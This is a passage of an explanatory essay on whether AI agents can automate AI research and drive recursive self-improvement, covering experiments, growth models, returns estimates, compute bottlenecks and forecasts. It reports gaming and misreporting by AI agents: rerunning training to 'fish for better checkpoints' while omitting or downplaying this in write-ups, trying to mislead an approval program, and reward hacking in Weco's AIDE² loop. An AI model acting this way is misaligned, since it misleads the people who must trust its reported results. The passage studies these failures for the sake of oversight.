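This result is compatible with the agents' success on alignment failures because the two tasks were quite different. For the alignment failures, the literature already contained methods that worked, and an agent could test in half an hour whether its own variation was better. Epoch's agents started from a strong method and had to find something missing from the literature they knew. Current agents seem to be very good at finding variations on known solutions and much worse at finding solutions unlike them.

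### Answering an open question

In both of those experiments, the agents had a specified score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues removed that help in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to review the agent's work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

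The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional money for experiments and full access to the web. They handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and some failures of rented machines. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed specialists in advance, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

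The papers themselves were poor, and the original authors rejected both.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents scored highest on originality, and their first ideas were much like those the human authors had started with. Most of the problems came when they followed up on those ideas. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-made datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas within the first ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but saw some promising results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent in the other study tried a few signals from inside the model,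 found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later criticized, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents needed to change the experiment, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer had never recommended acceptance. A good researcher with several hours and $1,500 left would probably have tried something else.

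Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and could compare it with their own answers, but their decisions were not borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model and its tools were probably not the main problem. The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the original authors.

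### Choosing between ideas

The agents in those studies had reasonable ideas but abandoned them for bad reasons, so it matters whether AI systems can tell a promising direction from an unpromising one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers decided which one in each pair was better. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

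With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing, and the models can't be reliably ranked against one another. Most of the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored closer to the 50 per cent expected by chance, even though those two were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The results show no sign of the steep improvement that models have made in programming.

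People find this difficult too. When Baig and colleagues first collected the researchers' opinions, the estimated rate of agreement was only 53 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their disagreements and the study excluded preferences they weren't confident about, and to 77 per cent for pairs with a clear difference in score. The benchmark therefore contains the easier cases. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have led to better research, and nobody has carried out the proposals to check.

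Anthropic has more encouraging results for smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than what the researcher did 51 per cent of the time. For the later Mythos Preview, the figure was 64 per cent.

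It is easier to beat someone's choice when you already know it was a mistake, as Anthropic acknowledges. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher's decisions were half good and half bad, a model with these two scores would win

0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 20 = 42 per cent

of the comparisons. The real proportion of bad decisions is unknown. But the improvement from 51 to 64 per cent took only about five months, and it came on exactly the decisions where a researcher most needs help. So models might become useful advisers on the next step of a project well before they can choose the project.

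### Results that look better than they are

An automated researcher is of limited use if someone has to check everything it reports. Both models in Epoch's first test repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made old methods sound new.

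Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts that their agents made, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the cheats were again reruns in the hope of a lucky score. In ten attempts the agents used training data that imitated the tests, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that approved each method. None of the cheats became the winning method, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Those agents tended instead to give up their exciting claims too easily.

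Cheating also makes the models harder to measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR considered neither number reliable. METR did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

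Honest mistakes may be harder to fix than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some research is so hard to supervise that people and agents will both miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a false conclusion. A monitor that looks for cheating would not catch these errors. The danger is greatest in the parts of design that have no score, where the agents' judgement is also weakest.

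### Loops that improve the researcher

Some developers have begun to automate the improvement of the research agent itself, though the terms for this are used rather loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different goals, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research. Systems also differ in how much of the work people still do.

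The start-up Weco built one of the more ambitious loops, AIDE². It started with an agent called AIDE, which, as AI Engineer explains, writes a program for a machine-learning problem, tests it, and then tries variations on the versions that do best. In AIDE², an outer agent changes this inner agent's tools and instructions, tests the new version on a set of problems, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Each cycle of the outer loop therefore contains a great many cycles of the inner one.

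In July 2026 the loop ran for eight days and about 100 steps, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). It went through seven versions of the inner agent without human help. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the result beat two years of tuning by hand. Two years is about 730 days, so the loop was roughly 90 times faster.

The inner agent's rate of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, also fell from 63 to 34 per cent, even though nobody had told it to stop. The outer loop judged each version by a hidden measure that the inner agent couldn't exploit, so versions that wasted effort on cheating tended to lose. This is a promising way to get better behaviour from a selection process, though 34 per cent is still alarmingly high.

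AIDE² shows that one agent can make another agent better at research tasks that have a clear score. For recursive self-improvement, the better agent must also be better at making the next improvement. To test this separately, an experimenter could run the outer loop once with the original agent in charge and once with the seventh version, giving both the same starting material, time and money. If the seventh version produced larger gains, earlier improvements would be helping to produce later ones. If the gains were the same, the process would be ordinary optimisation, however fast, and would probably slow down once it had found the easy changes.

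The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their list of such experiments, comes nearer to this in one respect, because its agents modify their own code and an improved agent therefore writes the next modification. The system keeps a branching archive of agents and selects them by their scores on two programming benchmarks. But programming skill is only a stand-in for the ability to improve an agent, and parts of the search process stay the same throughout.

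Both systems also change the software around a language model, such as its tools and instructions. This can greatly affect what the model achieves, but it doesn't produce a new model. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its tools would still have the blind spots it acquired in training, and removing those would require the slower, more expensive kind of experiment that Epoch's agents struggled with.

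### Who decides what to build

How far AI is from designing its own successor depends a good deal on how much of the work needs original ideas and good judgement. Anthropic argues that this share may be smaller than people assume. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. If Claude does all of that work while people choose the research direction, each person can direct far more work, and AI development speeds up even if Claude never learns to choose directions well.

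This is plausible, and it fits with Genewein and colleagues' finding that most algorithmic progress comes from many small changes. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score. Small changes still have to be chosen, however. An agent can try 150 methods if each takes half an hour on one chip, but it can't try that many on full-size models. Somebody has to guess which results from small models will hold up in full-size ones, and there is no published evidence that AI systems are good at this.

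A company could also use AI for nearly all the work and people for the few decisions that matter most. The result might be a superhuman successor that AI had largely built. That would satisfy a modest version of the claim, in which AI and people design the successor together, but it would not show whether a human-level system could do the job without people.

Labour seems to be divided roughly this way now. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a review of the evidence for the research organisation RAND, found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Similarly, according to FutureSearch, Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

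The most recent models do not seem to have changed this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks did not involve building AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence, and companies may have stronger systems that they haven't disclosed. Sarma and colleagues point out that no leading company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from ideas AI came up with. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the design comes from AI, even though they can see that it writes the code.

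## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If a human-level AI system designs a better successor, further progress depends on how much the successor's extra ability helps it with the next design. If it can find another improvement just as large, the process could continue for a long time. But designers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the designers get better, progress might slow to a stop a little above the level of the best human researchers.

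The optimistic assumption is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design it. If a successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, it can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 rounds, intelligence would be more than 100 times what it was at the start, if it can be measured on a scale where such ratios are meaningful.

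Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. In his example, a 10 per cent increase leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so even an infinite number of rounds would produce a system only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Every system in the series really is better than its maker. Recursive self-improvement happens, but an intelligence explosion doesn't. If the first system already matched the best human researcher, the series would still produce superhuman AI, just not very superhuman AI.

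Intelligence can grow without limit even if each round of improvement adds a smaller percentage than the last. This would happen if the gains were 10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5 (10 divided by the number of the round), although intelligence would take more than 600 rounds to double.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In Chalmers's example, each gain leads to another half as large, which is like a *k* of 0.5. Yudkowsky argues for a much higher value because an AI could use its discoveries to improve the equivalent of its brain, which people have never been able to do. Agriculture, science and computers all made later discoveries easier, but they didn't make human brains larger or faster.

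Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing such a machine. These objections seem right. One early success can't show how long such gains would continue, and the progress of research over decades is more useful evidence.

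### A growth equation for AI research

The usual mathematical model comes from economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise productivity, and several researchers have since applied it to AI. As Ord gives it, the rate of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is the level of the technology. For AI, it usually means efficiency, or how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power.
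- *t* is time, so d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which *A* increases.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- *β* (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling *A* reduces its percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent.

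With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. AI can change this because a more efficient system lets a company run more automated researchers on the same computers. If AI does all the research, and the company has a fixed amount of computing power *C*, the labour supply is

*L* = *C* × *A*.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

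If *λ* is larger than *β*, the power of *A* is above 1 and the growth rate keeps rising, because the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. This is a precise version of the seventh step in the argument for readily building superhuman AI. If *β* is larger, the growth rate falls.

Take an example in which *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. If the power is 0.8, then after *t* years

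*A* = (1 + 0.2*t*)^5,

and if the power is 1.2,

*A* = (1 − 0.2*t*)^−5.

The middle column below shows ordinary exponential growth, with a power of exactly 1.

| Years | Power 0.8 | Power 1 | Power 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

Each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before if the power is 0.8, and about 13 per cent less time if it is 1.2. In the second case, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit would prevent that, but the equation might still describe a large part of the rise.

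With noisy measurements, it would be hard to spot an explosion as it begins. After one year in the table, the slowing process has reached 2.5 and the explosive one only 3.1. The slowing process still achieves a 32-fold gain in five years, so diminishing returns don't necessarily mean slow progress.

### How large the returns have been

Published estimates usually give the ratio *λ*/*β*. Many authors call this ratio *r*, but Ord uses *r* for the whole power, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, but their values usually differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, for instance, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

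The ratio, which can be called the returns ratio, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At a ratio of 1.5, doubling the effort produces one and a half doublings of efficiency. That more than doubles the automated workforce, which can then supply the next doubling of effort with some to spare.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill, and adds a new one.

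| Study | What it draws on | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
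| Tadepalli (2026) | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which weakly supports an explosion. But most of the ranges also include values below 1, so they are consistent with either accelerating or slowing progress.

The data are weak in more ways than the ranges suggest. Tadepalli's estimate comes from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. At the central values, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so that it compares the number of doublings:

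ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) ≈ 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Both halves of this fraction are hard to measure. One of Tadepalli's sources, by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. For another, a team also led by Gundlach retrained older kinds of model to see what individual innovations contributed between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of the gain came from changes whose value depends on the size of the model. The other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over the entire period. If the first source is right, the returns ratio is about 1.4. If the second measures the right thing, it is about 0.1.

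Research effort is no easier to measure. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who in 2026 modelled AI as one part of an economy-wide feedback loop, estimate that staff numbers at AI companies have grown by roughly 140 per cent a year since the release of ChatGPT. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Using the 23 per cent figure instead would raise Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to more than 4.

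The two growth rates also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while the best figures for the cost of running AI cover April 2024 to November 2025. A new recruit may also take a year or more to contribute anything that makes models cheaper, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives only a rough estimate. The older fields may not tell us much about designing a superhuman successor either, since chess programs, for example, had a clear opponent to beat and fixed rules.

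### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the equation leaves out a difference between having more researchers and having better ones.

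Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing an automated task better counts as a gain in efficiency, on the assumption that quality and computing power can be traded for each other *within* a task.

Progress in efficiency alone eventually runs into the tasks that only people can do. Suppose a company has *L* human researchers and AI can do a share *α* of the tasks. Even with unlimited efficiency, the company's research effort can't exceed

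*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. At a *σ* of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks could multiply research effort by at most about 6. Automating 90 per cent could multiply it by about 370. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, *σ* would be 0 and the limits would be only 2 and 10. Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research.

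Progress in capability alone can't produce an explosion either, because it spreads the same amount of automated labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same computers run more researchers. An explosion in this model requires the returns ratios for efficiency and capability to each be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability starting from METR's figures for the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, and the central estimate is that each doubling of the length automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.

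That figure is based on only 15 tasks, all of which take people longer than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour would reduce it to about 30 per cent. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI agents have done much worse on research without those features. The central estimate for the return on capability, 3.45, may therefore be too high.

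Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 per cent, only efficiency did. Neither improved fast enough in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli points out that the 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges of values used, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

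The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other quantities combined.

This is surprising, because arguments about superhuman AI are mostly about capability. The model's simplifications may partly explain it. The model includes no limit from the computing power needed for experiments. It also treats an AI with superhuman judgement about research directions as only more efficient at choosing them, and it assumes people always have some tasks left to do. Tadepalli's results are therefore most relevant to the period before full automation, and are much less informative about what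 a superhuman designer could achieve.

### How quickly the loop can turn

Growth can outpace any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord gives the example

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × ln(*A*).

If *A* starts at 2 and *t* is in years, *A* reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. This could happen if *A* is the number of automated researchers and they help one another slightly, so each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. If improvement is continuous, only a narrow range of equations produces faster-than-exponential growth that always stays finite.

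But AI improves in steps, since somebody has to finish the successor before it can start designing anything. In that case, Ord shows, growth can become infinite only if the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of *A* to *A*. The sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

These gains are enormous, but the number after every round is finite, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. The continuous version, in which d*A*/d*t* equals *A* squared, becomes infinite after one year, but only because it ignores the time each round takes.

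If the generation time shrinks fast enough, however, the gains don't need to be large. Suppose the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many rounds would fit into four years, and adding the same small amount each time would be enough. Ord attributes this example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who imagined machines that design faster chips and then think faster because they run on them. The generation time has to fall quickly, though. If the rounds took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total would eventually exceed any number of years.

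The first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the speed of growth can depend on the time between generations. In Yudkowsky's account, each generation of neutrons was 0.06 per cent larger than the last, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. With the same gain per generation but no late neutrons, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling would still have taken about 1,155 generations, but they would have passed 1,200 times faster.

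Ord notes that an AI agent can redesign the software around a language model in seconds, though this improves only a small part of the system. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a replacement for today's chipmaking machines might take decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut the time for a full round of improvement to nearly zero.

Ord therefore expects a possible explosion to have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over the work and shortened each round from human to machine speed. When the rounds couldn't get any shorter, it might continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually it would level off. For example, suppose each round makes AI 50 per cent better. If a round takes a year, AI improves 1.5-fold a year. If it takes a month, AI improves by

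1.5^12 ≈ 130-fold a year.

In this example no improvement makes the next one any larger. The rounds simply come faster.

A human-level system could build a superhuman successor even if each round of improvement took five years, but to build one quickly it has to shorten the rounds or improve more in each one. Ord suggests that policymakers consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Generation times measure how long each round takes, which estimates of returns don't.

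Ord also warns that no estimate over a limited period can prove that an explosion is coming. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, AI would be speeding up dramatically, but growth would never become infinite if that pattern continued. A returns ratio above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the ratio may not stay above 1.

### Whether good ideas run out

Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion mainly because research gets harder as a field develops. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

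The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research productivity fell 18-fold. The doublings continued only because companies put far more labour and capital into research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers can't avoid this decline in productivity, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

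That seems right, but the growth equation already includes it, as *β*. What matters is whether the returns are still large enough, and the record for chips is better than the 18-fold fall makes it sound. Over 43 years, transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times. To keep up that pace, research effort had to grow about 18-fold, which is only 4.2 doublings. The returns ratio was therefore about

21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

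An 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research is not, by itself, good evidence against an intelligence explosion. If better chips had directly supplied the researchers and everything else the research needed, progress would have accelerated despite the fall. They didn't, since chip research also needs expensive equipment and factories. The ratio may also be much lower in future, because most forecasters think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade.

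Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the entire process, and that physical limits will eventually end it. Today's smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky answers the general worry about bottlenecks by arguing that an intelligent agent looks for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't try to push out the control rod that is stopping the chain reaction. An AI could get round some obstacles, such as a slow program, but it can't necessarily avoid the time it takes to build a factory.

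Physical limits are a good reason to expect any explosion to end, but they don't show where it will end. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. As Thorstad points out, population is now likely to level off at around 11 billion. Ord would accept that such a model eventually breaks down, but one that held until AI was a thousand times more efficient would still have described an extraordinary change.

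Another objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had led only to linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Computer chips have about 33 million times as many transistors as they did in 1972, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times more intelligent.

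Ord explains that the chess result is weaker evidence than it looks because an Elo rating is essentially a logarithm of playing strength. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale used. The proportionality thesis also depends on the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that a measure of intelligence on which it holds can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails.

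Efficiency at least has natural units, because you can count the tasks a system completes with a given amount of computing power. This is one reason researchers prefer to model it, even though it measures the supply of AI labour rather than intelligence.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that it is extraordinary to claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and that such a claim needs very strong evidence. The estimates of the returns ratio are not that strong. But Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Designing the first superhuman successor might not require going any further. His objections are therefore much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the claim that human-level AI could design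 something better than the best people.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

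Yet 16 interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have expressed both the worry and the doubt. Holding both views is reasonable, since AI research could become dangerously fast without the growth rate rising indefinitely. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate.

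Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched models overcome one supposed barrier after another. Some sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the numbers don't show what AI researchers in general think. The interviews also took place before most of the recent advances in mathematics and programming.

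The most prominent recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Automated researchers could meet this standard by being fast and numerous, even if they didn't think better than the best people.

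Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of their original scenario. At that speed, two years' worth of progress takes about 14 months.

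This figure is more relevant than a count of lines of code because it concerns progress itself. But it comes from one company, and the range is wide. It also measures how much AI helps now, and a single figure can't show whether that help makes further gains easier. Good coding tools could double the pace of progress once without leading to any further increase.

Forecasters therefore need to know how fast the effect is growing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a way to estimate this for programming. They took the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracted 1, estimated how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolated. Suppose someone applied the same method to the 1.7-fold effect on AI progress. The remainder is 0.7. If it doubled every six months, AI would speed up research 6.6-fold after 18 months, but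 if it doubled every year, the speedup would be only about 3-fold. The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows precisely.

The project's forecasts have also moved a lot. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report, describes an earlier revision that moved fully automated programming from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project deserves credit for revising its forecasts in both directions, but the size of the changes shows how little the evidence constrains the dates.

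thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and criticises forecasters for needing METR's report to take the companies' own accounts seriously. The same post reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon and wants developers to pause. If METR repeats its estimate in a few months, the change in the figure should reveal more about the returns to AI research than the first estimate did, because it will begin to show whether AI's contribution is growing or has levelled off.

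## Computing power, data and experiments as limits on speed

A human-level AI system might write a program in minutes that would take a person a week, but a three-month training run still takes three months. How soon it could finish a successor therefore depends a good deal on how much of the development time is spent waiting, and on whether a better designer could reduce the wait.

### What a faster designer cannot hurry

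Suppose researchers spend 90 per cent of a research cycle reading, thinking and programming, and the other 10 per cent waiting for experiments. An AI system then does the 90 per cent 100 times faster, while the wait stays the same. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle runs

1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1) = 1 / 0.109 ≈ 9.2 times as fast.

If the cycle used to take ten months, it now takes about 33 days, 30 of which are spent waiting for experiments. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the wait instead raises it to about 17. Once the AI thinks quickly, shortening experiments therefore speeds up the cycle more than making the AI even faster.

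The real proportions are unknown. If a company produces one new model a year and the training run takes three months, speeding up everything else could give it at most four a year. But this limit, which follows from Amdahl's law, assumes that the training run can't change, and a good designer would try to change it. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could keep improving one model with further training instead of starting again, or use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. Nobody knows how much either could speed up development.

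A series of experiments also takes longer when each depends on the result of the last. If each one takes a week, the series can include only 52 a year, no matter how quickly the AI designs them or how many copies of it there are.

### How far thinking can replace computing power

A careful researcher may learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten. Thinking can therefore replace some computing power, and economists measure how much with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Tadepalli's model used this measure for different research tasks, but here it applies to labour and computing power.

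The elasticity, *σ*, describes how a company's mix of computing and researchers responds to their relative prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If *σ* is 2, the company will use 2² = 4 times as much computing per researcher, and if *σ* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as much. When *σ* is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually limits progress.

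A common formula for total research effort, if labour *L* and computing power *K* are equally important and both start at 1, is

*R* = (0.5*K*^*ρ* + 0.5*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and the computers stay the same.

| Elasticity *σ* | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
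| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

The row for 0.83 matches an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought. In that example, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. But the ceiling rises very quickly as *σ* approaches 1, and is already 512-fold at 0.9. So an elasticity below 1 can rule out endless acceleration and still allow progress that would seem explosive to people living through it.

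### Two answers from the same companies

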